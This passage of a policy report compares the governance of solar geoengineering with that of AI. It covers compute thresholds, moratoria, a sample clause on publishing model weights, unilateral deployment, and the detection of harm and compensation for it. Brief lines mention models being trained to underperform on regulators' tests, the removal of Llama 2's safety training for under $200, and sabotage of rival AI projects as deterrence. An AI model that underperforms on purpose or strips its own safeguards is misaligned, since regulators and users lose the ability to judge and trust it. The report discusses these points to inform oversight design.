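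But compute is an input. It is more like the fuel an aerosol fleet burns than the sunlight it reflects, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate h continues, a capability that needs C₀ operations today will need, after t months,

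C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

After two years the same capability takes an eighth of the compute, so a model just over a limit of 10^26 would have an equally capable successor at about 1.3 × 10^25. Parson and Keith's two thresholds are 10,000 times apart. Two compute thresholds with the same gap would lose their meaning in about nine years, because by then a model as capable as one at the upper threshold would fall below the lower one. By contrast, a hundredth of a watt per square metre will have the same effect in 2035 as it does now.

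Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools, or they can train a small model on a large one's answers. These gains may not show up in the total compute used to train the model itself.

The number of users roughly measures how many people a fault or a withdrawal could affect. It works badly as a threshold for a moratorium because it is known only after release, and even then nobody can count the users of an open-weight model. It is also a poor guide to harm, since a system with few users may do essential work and a model that is very good at hacking can be dangerous with one user.

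AI has no single measure comparable to radiative forcing in solar geoengineering. A workable substitute would use a compute threshold to select which models a regulator tests, and the test results to decide which rules apply. It would measure dependence by how much of an essential function would stop if the system disappeared, and for how long. Test results are easier to dispute than physical measurements, and a developer may train a model to do badly on the tests, so someone outside the company has to write and run them.

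### Stopping something that people already use

The CBD moratorium put nobody out of work and interrupted no service, which is probably why governments could agree to it by consensus. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how an AI pause would go. More than a billion people use AI, some of them would have no fallback during a pause, and AI companies have revenue to defend in court.

An AI moratorium can therefore do harm by itself, unlike a moratorium on aerosol flights today. The amount of harm depends on what the AI moratorium stops.

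| What stops | Who feels it first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Developers and investors | Detecting hidden or foreign training runs |
| Releasing new models | Customers waiting for improvements | Developers may still use the models internally |
| Publishing new weights | Researchers and firms that rely on open models | Copies already published remain |
| Using existing models | Everyone who depends on them | Needs fallbacks and a phase-out |

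The 2023 letter would have stopped only the training of more powerful models, so no user would have lost a service. The June 2026 order against Anthropic interrupted the use of two existing models, and did little harm mainly because they were three days old. If a law required companies to "halt AI" without specifying which of these rows it meant, a judge would have to guess, and a hospital might learn that its AI system was covered only when the service stopped.

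Existing use also shifts the burden of proof. Before a technology is in use, the only loss from delay is the benefits the technology might have brought, and it is reasonable to ask the developer to show that it is safe. Once people depend on it, a regulator has to compare the harm of continuing with the harm of stopping. This favours whoever deployed first, so a moratorium is most useful before a new use begins.

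Lifting a pause can itself cause a sudden jump in the size of training runs. Suppose the largest run developers can afford grows fourfold a year. If a two-year pause ended overnight, the next run could be sixteen times larger than the last one before the pause, and nobody would have experience with the sizes in between. If the regulator instead let the permitted size double every three months, the limit would take another two years to catch up with what developers could afford. This gradual increase resembles the slow phase-out of aerosol cooling, and the temptation to hurry would be similar.

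### A drafting checklist and a sample clause

The checklist and the clause are this report's own suggestions. They come from the gaps described above, not from any treaty or bill.

1. Name the act that stops: training, release, publication of weights or existing use.
2. Say whom the rule binds, including private companies and government agencies, and what happens to work that moves abroad.
3. Define the scope with something that an outsider can measure, and name who updates the measure and how often.
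4. Replace "small" and "controlled" with numbers and a list of required safeguards.
5. Write lifting conditions that somebody could in principle meet. If nobody could, call the measure a ban and defend it as one.
6. Name the person or body that decides whether the conditions are met, and set a deadline for the decision.
7. Protect people who already depend on the technology, with a notice period long enough to use their fallbacks.
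8. Require reports, and attach a consequence to silence. The CBD secretariat could only ask again.
9. Make the rule take effect without waiting for dozens of ratifications, if there is any lawful way to do so.
10. Set an expiry date and decide how fast the restriction loosens.

The sample clause covers only the publication of model weights, because nobody can recall published weights and pausing publication interrupts no existing service. The figures in the clause are placeholders.

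> **Suspending publication of certain model weights**
>
> 1. No person, company or public body may publish the weights of a restricted model.
> 2. A model is restricted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if it reaches a danger level that the Regulator has listed for cyberattacks, biological weapons or unsupervised action. The count includes the training of any model whose weights or outputs the developer used to build it.
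> 3. After notifying the Regulator, a developer may publish a model whose training used fewer than 10^23 operations and that reaches no listed level. Publishing any other unrestricted model requires the Regulator's approval, which the Regulator must give or refuse within 60 days.
> 4. A developer may give a restricted model to named researchers who run it on secured machines, keep a record of its use and have no right to copy it.
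> 5. This clause does not forbid using weights that were lawfully published before it took effect.
> 6. The Regulator must lift the suspension for a type of model when an independent panel finds, in a published report, that its plausible misuse would be tolerable even if the model could never be recalled. The panel must include people whom misuse could harm. It must answer an application within six months and give reasons for a refusal.
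> 7. The Regulator must review the figures and danger levels every six months. If it misses a review, they remain in force.
> 8. This clause expires after two years unless the legislature renews it.

Paragraph 6 sets a demanding condition, and developers of open models will say that no panel would ever find it satisfied. They could test that complaint by applying for a narrow type of model, such as one that only reads X-rays. Paragraph 8 may make the suspension too easy to end, because a legislature could let it lapse simply by being busy. The clause also doesn't stop a developer in another country from publishing similar weights the following week.

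## Preparing for deployment by a single actor

A moratorium on geoengineering would have the same weakness as the sample clause on model weights, because someone it didn't bind could still go ahead. If one state, company or rich individual started cooling the planet, it would affect everyone else. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about how likely someone is to do this and what the rest of the world could do in response.

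### Why low cost looked dangerous

*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) put the cost of lifting a million tonnes of material a year into the stratosphere at $10 billion to $30 billion, roughly in line with a 1992 American estimate. By comparison, *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites an estimate of $4 trillion a year for cutting the world's net emissions to zero.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* (2008) that this difference changes who has to cooperate. Emissions cuts work only if many countries pay for a benefit they all share, so each is tempted to let the others pay. But one country could pay for solar geoengineering by itself and still gain more than it spent.

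Suppose a degree of cooling is worth $1 trillion a year to the world, and one badly affected country would get 5% of that, or $50 billion. If the programme cost $18 billion a year, as Smith estimates, the country could pay for all of it and be $32 billion a year better off. Any country that expected more than 1.8% of the benefit would also gain by acting alone.

The political scientist David Victor worried about individuals as well. In *On the regulation of geoengineering* (2008), he imagined a "Greenfinger", a very rich person who appoints himself protector of the planet.

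*The Geoengineering Put* predicts that the countries with the worst climate damage will have the strongest reason to act. A credible threat from one of them might also push other countries to organise a joint deployment first, so that country could influence the outcome without deploying anything itself.

### The keenest state sets the temperature

Economists call a country a free rider if it enjoys a shared benefit without paying for it. Martin Weitzman and Gernot Wagner coined the term "free driver" for the opposite, a country that supplies more of something than the others want.

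Suppose three states want 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0°C of cooling. Cooling from different fleets adds up, and no state can reduce the cooling others produce by keeping its own fleet grounded. If the first state supplies 0.2°C, the second will add 0.3°C and the third another 0.5°C, for a total of 1.0°C. If the first two do nothing, the third will supply the full 1.0°C itself.

How bad that is depends on how harmful too much cooling is. The table sums the gaps between the cooling each state wants and the cooling it gets, first weighting excess and shortfall equally, then weighting each degree of excess three times as heavily.

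| Cooling | Total loss, counted equally | Total loss, excess counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.2°C | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5°C | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.0°C (free driver) | 1.3 | 3.9 |

If too much cooling and too little are equally harmful, the free driver's choice is worse than a compromise at 0.5°C but better than no cooling. If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, the free driver's choice is by far the worst of the four.

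In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), Weitzman proposed a vote with a raised majority. Suppose that the states vote on each small increase in cooling. An increase helps every state that still wants more by u and hurts every state that already has enough by o. It does more good than harm if the share of states in favour is above

o / (o + u)

If too much cooling is as harmful as too little, the required share is one half. Two of the three states would vote for cooling up to 0.5°C and only one would vote for more, so the cooling stops at 0.5°C. If too much is three times as harmful, the required share is 75%, so all three states must agree and the cooling stops at 0.2°C. These are the best levels in the table. But the rule requires the state that wants the most cooling to accept a result it could ignore.

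It might also miss its target. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (2026), Roberts and Dakota Gruener of Reflective discuss a factor-of-two disagreement over basic aerosol physics. With that much uncertainty, a fleet sized for 1.0°C of cooling could produce noticeably more or less.

### When everyone wants the same thing

The free-driver problem arises because states want different temperatures. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that occurs even among people who mean well and want the same outcome. In one of its examples, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet through geoengineering, and each estimates whether that would do more good than harm. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth overestimates the benefits and goes ahead.

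When any one actor can act for all, the decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic estimate, and an unusually optimistic estimate is likely to be wrong. If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

Requiring even one other actor to agree makes a large difference. The next table is for the same ten actors, each of whom also has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing something good.

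| Actors who must agree | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a good action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | almost none |
| 2 | 9% | almost none |
| 3 | 1% | almost none |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| 10 | almost none | 40% |

Giving everyone a veto just turns the problem round, since the most pessimistic estimate then decides.

The 40% figure assumes that the ten actors make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same climate model, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that anyone goes ahead would fall to 5%, but second and third opinions would add no information.

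Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The actors can pool their evidence before anyone decides. Each can lower its own estimate of the action's value, as a sensible bidder at an auction does because the winner has usually overvalued the goods. Or they can defer to the judgement of the group. Deferring will sometimes hold back a lone dissenter who is right. This is a serious drawback, though less so when the dissenter can wait and argue the case than when delay would be disastrous.

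### Reasons to doubt that anyone could do it alone

Joshua Horton disputed the premise in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (2011). He argued that paying for the flights is the easy part. A programme that changes the climate is visible and has to run for decades, so opponents have time to impose sanctions, put pressure on allies, attack the aircraft or start a counter-programme. Two uncoordinated fleets would also interfere with each other. A state that wants a particular temperature therefore has good reason to bargain. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) similarly concludes that one powerful state could start alone but would probably not sustain the programme for the decades required.

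Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, tried to count the states capable of deploying it. They assumed 1°C of cooling by 2050, an extreme case that they don't consider sensible but that some influential people have discussed. It would take from under a hundred to several hundred specially designed aircraft. Only ten states have companies able to develop such aircraft or engines: the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The aircraft would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics on both sides of the equator, which Germany, Japan and Canada lack today but could probably obtain.

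Horton and colleagues then concluded that, of the ten, only the United States and China could carry on against strong opposition. Both economies are more than twice the size of India's, the next largest. In their account, neither Greenfinger nor a company is likely to manage deployment, because aerospace firms depend heavily on their home governments and would hardly build the planes against those governments' wishes. In November 2026 the Salata Institute reported the similar finding about rogue players mentioned earlier.

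The unilateralist's curse is weaker if only two superpowers can act instead of ten states. If each state has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so falls from 40% to about 10%. But the free-driver problem remains, since either superpower could be the driver. Horton and colleagues think nobody can know in the abstract whether one superpower could stop the other, and that a dispute between them could be very dangerous.

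Horton and colleagues' result also depends on the scenario they chose. A slower programme of 0.2°C needs fewer planes and might provoke less opposition, and a smaller state could act with a superpower's quiet approval. They cite three Cold War disputes as support, over research in Antarctica, nuclear tests in the atmosphere and experiments in space. The nuclear dispute shows that superpower control can be incomplete. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but France tested there until 1974 and China until 1980.

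Bargaining doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira modelled coalitions of regions in 2013 and found that members have an incentive to keep the coalition as small as possible while still powerful enough to deploy. Suppose a coalition in the three-state example sets the cooling at the average of what its members want. The two states that want the most cooling would choose 0.75°C by themselves. Admitting the third would lower the average to 0.57°C, so they have a reason to leave it out.

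### Warming the planet back up

A state that could not stop the flights might try to cancel their effect, which is called counter-geoengineering. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) distinguishes adding something that warms the planet, such as a powerful greenhouse gas, from removing or spoiling the reflective particles. Nobody has developed either method. The first may be feasible, but the second is much more speculative.

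If the threat of counter-geoengineering were believable, a free driver might prefer to negotiate. An article from the London School of Economics describes a two-round game that tests this, published by Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz in 2019. Two countries or blocs with different preferred temperatures first decide whether to join a treaty. In the game, counter-geoengineering prevents the free-driver outcome. Depending on how far apart their preferred temperatures are, the countries may instead deploy together, agree that neither will intervene, or deploy opposing interventions against each other.

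The two sides could end up producing large amounts of cooling and warming that mostly cancel out. Suppose one state wants 1.0°C of cooling and its opponent wants 0.2°C. The first cools by 1.0°C, the second adds 0.8°C of warming, the first adds another 0.8°C of cooling, and so on. After five rounds, one side is supplying 4.2°C of cooling and the other 4.0°C of warming, leaving 0.2°C of net cooling. Real states would probably stop sooner because of the expense. But each round increases the damage if one side's system fails, and even an agreed end would be awkward because the particles would soon fall out, whereas some of the warming gases would last longer.

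### What the negotiators cared about

Most of these models assume that a state decides how much cooling it wants based on the climate. Exercises led by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, give some reason to doubt that. In the three crisis simulations that ended without a framework for governing aerosol injection, players had two days, and each had their own aims and limits on what they could accept. According to ARIA, which funded the work, strategic competition and state sovereignty drove the talks, rather than climate concerns. Players often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on, and misinformation went unchallenged. Countries that could not produce or check evidence could not take part on equal terms.

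The participants were playing roles in exercises that the organisers had designed to reflect present-day tensions, so some rivalry was built in. But Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the states and industries involved, also finds that governments and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage. A state that deploys for prestige or as a threat may choose a level that could not be predicted by studying its climate.

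The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) presents four scenarios set in 2036, developed with more than 250 people and a separate group of 22 experts. In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere and nobody can verify it. A false accusation could start a conflict without any deployment. The centre therefore recommends independent monitoring, whatever a government thinks of the technology. Trish Lavery, who led the scenario work, told ARIA that a country which never wants geoengineering may still want to know "what it means if it's done to you".

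### Make Sunsets and the balloon problem

In 2022, Make Sunsets carried out the first well-known private releases, launching balloons from Baja California with only a few grams of sulphur dioxide. This prompted the Mexican announcement discussed in the previous section. After the company moved its launches to the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information in April 2025, including where it was launching and how it obtained the gas. The agency acted under air-pollution law, because sulphur dioxide was already regulated as a pollutant. Neither government had a procedure for deciding whether to allow attempts to cool the planet.

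The company initially sold "cooling credits" at $10 each, saying that one gram of sulphur dioxide offsets a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. The rough figures used earlier were 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year for a degree of cooling and 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a degree of warming, which imply that a gram offsets about a fifth of a ton. At $10 a gram, a degree of cooling would cost $100 trillion a year, close to the world's annual economic output.

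*Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, by Reynolds and Wagner, considers deployment by non-state groups using large numbers of small balloons. MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare* describes hobby kits costing as little as $25 and a campaign that could be organised through social media and crowdfunding. But each balloon would carry only a few kilograms. At 3 kg per balloon, cooling the planet by 0.1°C would take about 333 million balloons a year, or more than 900,000 a day. A movement of that size could not stay secret, though governments might find it harder to stop than a fleet of aircraft because it would have no airfield to close.

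### Stardust

Stardust Solutions has a more serious plan. It is using its $60 million to develop a particle, equipment for releasing it and a way of monitoring it. According to *SRM Governance Horizons* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2025), the company aims to have a deployable system by 2030. The company says its particle is inert and safe, and that governments should decide whether to use the system.

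Critics object that a firm whose investors profit only if governments buy the system should not be the main source of evidence about its safety. Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official whom Stardust hired to advise on governance, urged the company in 2024 to be much more open. Stardust has since begun to publish. *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) studies how candidate particles take up substances in the stratosphere, and its disclosure lists three authors who work for the company. Outsiders can now check that work, but it is not independent of Stardust. Horton and colleagues consider sulphur the only material with a clear path to deployment, because solid particles involve more scientific uncertainty.

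The company told Politico in October 2025 that it hoped to begin controlled outdoor experiments as early as April 2026, in which the particles would stay inside a modified plane flying at about 18 km. The status of those tests in late 2026 is uncertain. A plane carrying a sealed experiment looks like any other high-altitude flight from the ground, so outsiders depend on the company to tell them whether a test has happened.

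Stardust could not cool the planet alone, because it would need a fleet and a government willing to protect it. But by selling its system, it could let states skip years of development, which would increase the number able to start deployment unilaterally. If Horton and colleagues are right that power limits states more than technology does, a purchased system would help a small state much less than the seller might suggest.

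There is still dispute over whether such companies have a legitimate place. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit of more than 250 people in October, which showed that the field was becoming less secretive but remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. DSG says in *Big ambitions, bigger questions* that it left Reykjavik with mixed feelings about where the field is heading.

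### Publishing weights needs no fleet

ARIA says that AI safety has run into similar obstacles, because states worry about sovereignty, advantage and who might act first. It does not develop the comparison, so the rest of the comparison in this report is inference.

Horton's reasons for calling unilateral geoengineering a myth mostly don't apply to open-weight models. Aircraft have to release aerosols every day for decades, and opponents can ground them. A developer only has to publish weights once, and opponents then cannot reach the copies on thousands of private computers. Nobody can count all the copies either, because a website's download count leaves out those that people pass to each other. An extra copy also costs almost nothing to make, whereas every extra balloon used to release aerosols adds to the cost of a programme.

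Model weights can leak even when a developer limits who receives them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. If 1,000 people have access and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. People who obtain the weights can also remove safeguards inside the model. Gade and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, a later Meta model, for less than $200.

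The free-driver problem also arises when governments decide which AI models may be published. If three governments would each allow publication up to a different level of ability, the most permissive one sets the level for all three, and unlike a temperature, that level can never come down again. The other two can forbid their own companies to publish, but their citizens and enemies can still download the third country's models.

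Open weights also have substantial benefits. Independent researchers can study them, small firms can adapt them without a supplier's permission, and users can keep running a model if the company behind it shuts it down. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks. Such judgements depend partly on marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. This test is reasonable for one release but can mislead over a series, because each publisher can argue that its model adds little to the one before. The first publisher to cross a dangerous level then accepts that risk on everyone's behalf.

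The unilateralist's curse also recurs with every generation of models. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous model in each of three generations, the chance of at least one such release is 79%.

### Rivals have more to gain from a deal

Competition between AI developers differs from the free-driver problem in solar geoengineering. A free driver wants a certain amount of cooling and has no reason to supply more after reaching it. An AI developer's profit depends on being ahead of its rivals, so it has a reason to keep making its systems more capable as long as a rival might overtake it.

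Suppose two developers are deciding whether to skip six months of testing. A developer that releases early takes $3 billion of business from a rival that waits, but adds $1 billion to its own expected legal and repair costs. Whatever the other does, each is $2 billion better off releasing early. But if both do so, neither takes business from the other, each loses $1 billion, and the public bears any further harm.

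Both developers would therefore gain from a binding agreement to finish the tests, even if they cared nothing for the public. The free driver in the three-state example already has the temperature it wants, so the other states have to offer it something or threaten it. AI rivalry should be easier to settle in this respect. But each developer needs to know that the other is keeping the agreement, and competition law may treat a private pact to delay products as a cartel. A regulator that imposed the same testing period on both would avoid the legal problem.

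More openness can sometimes increase risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, extra teams, greater hostility between them and better information about one another's progress can all raise the danger. Better information can do so partly because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The model assumes a winner-takes-all race, which makes this effect stronger than it would be in a market with room for several firms.

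### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would hold back from trying to dominate others through a very powerful AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The proposal's supporters argue that states are likely to threaten each other this way in any case, and that clear limits and communication would make the situation safer.

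Sabotage, like counter-geoengineering, is meant to make acting alone pointless so that states negotiate, but both could lead to escalation instead. A state could start warming the planet back up years after the cooling flights began, whereas sabotage has to succeed before anyone copies the finished model.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, have questioned whether the threat would be stable. There is no agreement on which projects would justify an attack, and a rival may not be able to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. A government that suspects it is about to be attacked might hurry or hide its work. A mistaken attack could start a war. Data centres also serve ordinary customers, so sabotage, unlike counter-geoengineering, could suddenly cut off a service that hospitals and offices depend on.

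### Which responses transfer

The four main responses to unilateral geoengineering all have some use for AI before anyone publishes the weights. Almost none of them helps afterwards.

| Response | Aerosol fleet | Training and releasing the strongest models | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the few capable actors | Promising if the United States and China both join | Useful while few developers can train such models | No use: every holder of a copy is capable |
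| Notice before acting | Years of aircraft development give some warning anyway | Useful, but someone has to require it | Too late, except to warn those at risk |
| Control of scarce inputs | High-altitude aircraft and engines | Advanced chips | Little use: running a copy takes far less computing than training |
| A joint decision rule | A raised majority, if the keenest state accepts it | A panel with no stake in the release | Can cover the next model only |

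An agreement among the leading developers would probably only delay publication of a given ability. If the best developer outside the agreement is eight months behind, the delay is about eight months. Controlling chips could widen that gap, but only until falling computing requirements closed it again. Both measures should therefore come with a plan for using the delay.

Notice is the least burdensome of the four. A developer could tell a regulator and outside experts 60 days before publishing weights, which would let them pool evidence, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. This would do little to intensify a race, since rivals will see the finished model soon anyway. Regular public reports on how close each developer is to its next breakthrough would be riskier, if Armstrong and colleagues are right.

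Releasing model weights should require more support than most joint decisions, because a wrong release, unlike a wrong refusal, cannot be corrected later. If a wrong release does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal, Weitzman's formula requires 90% support. The formula assumes that the voters are the people affected. Rival developers would be poor substitutes, because they might vote down a competitor's product or trade approvals with each other. The voting panel also needs members who use different evidence, because otherwise their votes would not be independent.

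Other organisations still need to prepare for a release they cannot prevent. If the benefits office learns that a model able to forge convincing medical letters will be public in 60 days, it can use that time to arrange direct checks with doctors' surgeries and decide which claims to pay while a check is pending. Without notice, it would have to do this after the first forged letters had arrived, while genuine claimants waited for their money.

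## Detecting harm after deployment and deciding when to stop

Some harms become apparent only after someone has collected many records, whereas a forged letter is easy to recognise once somebody checks it. Until then, a slowly weakening monsoon, or an AI system that wrongly refuses one more claimant in every thousand, looks like chance variation. Whoever runs the geoengineering programme or the AI system has to decide whether to continue while the records are still being collected.

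### Go slowly and keep watching

The standard advice for solar geoengineering is to start with very little cooling, increase it slowly and compare the results with predictions. David Keith and Peter Irvine point out in the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *Governance of the Deployment of Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that scaling up quickly would cause sudden changes, just as stopping quickly would.

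In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) calls this stage "monitored cooling", a ramp-up that operators could pause, adjust or reverse. It would follow a research programme of at least ten years and $370 million. In *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, Waxman, Spector and colleagues at Stardust (2026) propose starting with a pilot far below 0.3 watts per square metre, which is about the effect of the sun's 11-year cycle. Instruments would have to measure the particles well enough to calculate the local forcing to within about 10%.

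*A Fate Worse Than Warming* warns that a free driver, an actor able to deploy geoengineering alone, might go too fast. Models may also miss rare tipping points, so operators could be comparing the results with the wrong predictions.

Another weakness, even if everyone behaves well, is that the effects of cooling are harder to detect when there is less of it.

### How long detection takes

In *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019) modelled a programme that provides 1.7°C of cooling by 2100 to hold warming at 1.5°C on a moderate emissions path. They compared the resulting climate with that of an equally warm world with less greenhouse gas, so any difference was a side effect of using particles instead of emissions cuts. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded natural variation.

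Global rainfall passed that test after 11 years. In many places, changes in temperature and rainfall had not passed it by the end of the century. Rainfall minus evaporation, which matters more to rivers and soils, passed on only 30% of the land area.

Other studies address easier questions and find that detection takes less time. The table includes two that Petchetti and Visioni (2026) summarise alongside their own in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*.

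| Question | Programme assumed | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of seven latitudes is an uncoordinated actor using? (Dong and colleagues) | Injection at a single latitude, with no common temperature target | About 2 years |
| Has anyone started a programme? (Labe and colleagues) | Warming held at 1.5°C from 2035 | About 5 years |
| Which of five coordinated strategies is in use? (Petchetti and Visioni) | 0.5°C of cooling, phased in over ten years | 8 to 14 years |
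| Has global rainfall changed? (MacMartin and colleagues) | 1.7°C of cooling by 2100 | 11 years |
| Has the local climate changed? (MacMartin and colleagues) | The same | Beyond 2100 in many regions |

All of these times come from simulations. Petchetti and Visioni used one climate model and three runs of each strategy, so getting an answer could take longer in the real climate. At best, their method identified the right strategy 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

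Two of their results matter for monitoring in general. Global temperature was almost useless for telling the strategies apart, because the simulated operators adjusted every strategy to reach the same temperature. A measure that operators keep on target will look fine whatever else is going wrong. They also tested how well the method recognised one of the strategies at different levels of cooling. The probability it gave to the right answer never rose above 41% with the least cooling, but reached 91% with the most. A slow increase therefore keeps any harm small but also delays its detection.

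The results for local climate are partly reassuring, since a change that nobody can detect in 80 years is often small, though it can still leave farmers with less water.

*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* suggests that effects could be detected sooner by raising and lowering the amount of particles in a known pattern and looking for the same pattern in the climate. Each cycle would still take years with particles that stay in the air for a year or two.

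### Blame for a drought that would have happened anyway

Suppose the world has 50 farming regions, each with a one-in-20 chance of severe drought in any year, independent of the others. The chance that at least one region has a severe drought in the programme's first year is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

That figure is for a programme that has no effect on rainfall. Neighbouring regions often suffer together, which lowers the figure somewhat, but a government that starts cooling the planet should still expect a disaster somewhere early on and to be accused of causing it.

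Heat could cause the same problem. In a 2022 modelling study by Keys and colleagues, up to 55% of the world's people lived in places that kept warming during the first decade of a programme, even though the global average temperature had stabilised. Waxman and colleagues concede that regional swings could outweigh the programme's effect for years to decades and make a working programme look like a failure.

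A government facing an angry public may then stop the flights. Stopping a programme that has run for decades could cause a termination shock, and it wouldn't bring the rain back if the programme hadn't caused the drought. Operators can just as easily make the opposite mistake. After years of explaining that droughts are natural, they may say the same about one the programme caused.

### Liability or insurance

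The traditional remedy is liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects is an international precedent. It makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. But Canada could pick up the debris and identify its owner, and a drought leaves no comparable evidence of who caused it.

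Scientists can instead estimate how much the programme changed the odds. If a drought has probability P₀ in a year without the programme and P₁ with it, the share of the risk that comes from the programme is

1 − P₀/P₁

If the programme raises the odds of drought from one in 20 to one in 15, 25% of the droughts would not have happened without it. A court that asks whether the programme "more likely than not" caused a drought would always answer no, because that standard requires the risk to have doubled, and nobody affected would be compensated. A court could instead award a quarter of the damages each time, but it would need to trust the two probabilities. Observing the change directly, with the standard of proof used for AI errors below, would take about 3,100 years with the programme and another 3,100 without it. The evidence would therefore have to come from climate models, and each side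 would hire its own modellers.

Even with a perfect model, people would still disagree about which baseline to use when judging harm. A country might have less rain than in 1990 but more than it would have had without the cooling. Supporters of liability can still argue that it gives operators a reason to be careful and gives victims a finding of who was responsible.

Horton and Keith proposed parametric insurance in 2019 as a way around the problem of proof. Such a policy pays a fixed sum when a measurement crosses a set level, whatever the cause. States that favour deployment would subsidise policies for states that fear it. For example, a policy that pays $100 million when a season's rainfall falls to a level expected once in 20 years would cost about $5 million a year before expenses. If the programme raised the odds to one in 15, the cost would rise by about $1.7 million a year, and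 the subsidising states could agree to pay the increase. States that believe the side effects are small should expect this promise to cost them little, so a refusal to make it would suggest that they expect larger effects.

However, the measurement can miss the harm. During Malawi's drought of 2015–16, more than six million people needed food aid, but the country's drought insurance initially paid nothing because the insurer's model assumed a type of maize that many farmers no longer grew. After a review, the insurer paid about $8 million, months late.

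Other objections are harder to fix with a better index. Insurance covers losses that people can measure and price, which excludes the loss of a way of life. It also doesn't determine who was at fault, so an operator has less reason to be careful if its premiums don't depend on its conduct. Supporting states would also pay for many droughts caused by greenhouse gases. They might tire of this after twenty years, while the insured people would still be living under the particles.

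The two remedies could work together. Insurance could pay quickly for droughts and floods, with liability reserved for operators who break an agreed limit.

For AI, the equivalent of event-based insurance is a payment that doesn't depend on showing what the software did. The benefits office could pay emergency rent to anyone who wins an appeal, whether the mistake came from the AI, an officer or a badly designed form. This scheme is an inference from Horton and Keith's idea, and it would miss people who never appeal. New EU product liability rules instead make it easier to establish what caused the harm. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a court can presume a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The rules apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would exclude most wrongly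 refused benefits.

### The argument over measurement in late 2026

Doron Kushnir and three co-authors argue that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision about sunlight reflection technology would need. The legal website Lawfare published their article, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, on 3 December 2026.

Kushnir works for Stardust, which hopes to sell engineered particles. So do two of the co-authors, Roby Yahav and Amyad Spector, and E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* names Spector as a co-founder. The fourth, Matthew Waxman, is a law professor at Columbia University who advises the company as a consultant. (The Waxman who led the paper on safety requirements is Eli Waxman of Stardust.)

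*From Particles to Policy*, which the same four people published in May, sets out the argument at length. It proposes judging operators by the forcing from the particle layer, which any state with suitable instruments could estimate, rather than by the weather that follows. Manufacturers would also put chemical tags in the particles, so that a sample from the stratosphere would show who made them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a state blames another's flights for a severe drought. If measurements show that the accused state kept within its agreed forcing, the claim fails, whether or not there was a drought.

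That rule would protect an operator from false blame and settle disputes in months instead of decades. But a programme can keep to its limit and still shift rainfall. People harmed in that way would have no claim, so the rule needs to be combined with something like Horton and Keith's insurance.

The four also say that both measuring tools depend on purpose-built solid particles. This is convincing for the tags but less so for forcing, since satellites measured how the sulphate from Pinatubo changed the planet's energy balance. The distinction matters commercially because Stardust is seeking patents on its particles as a key part of its business strategy, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*.

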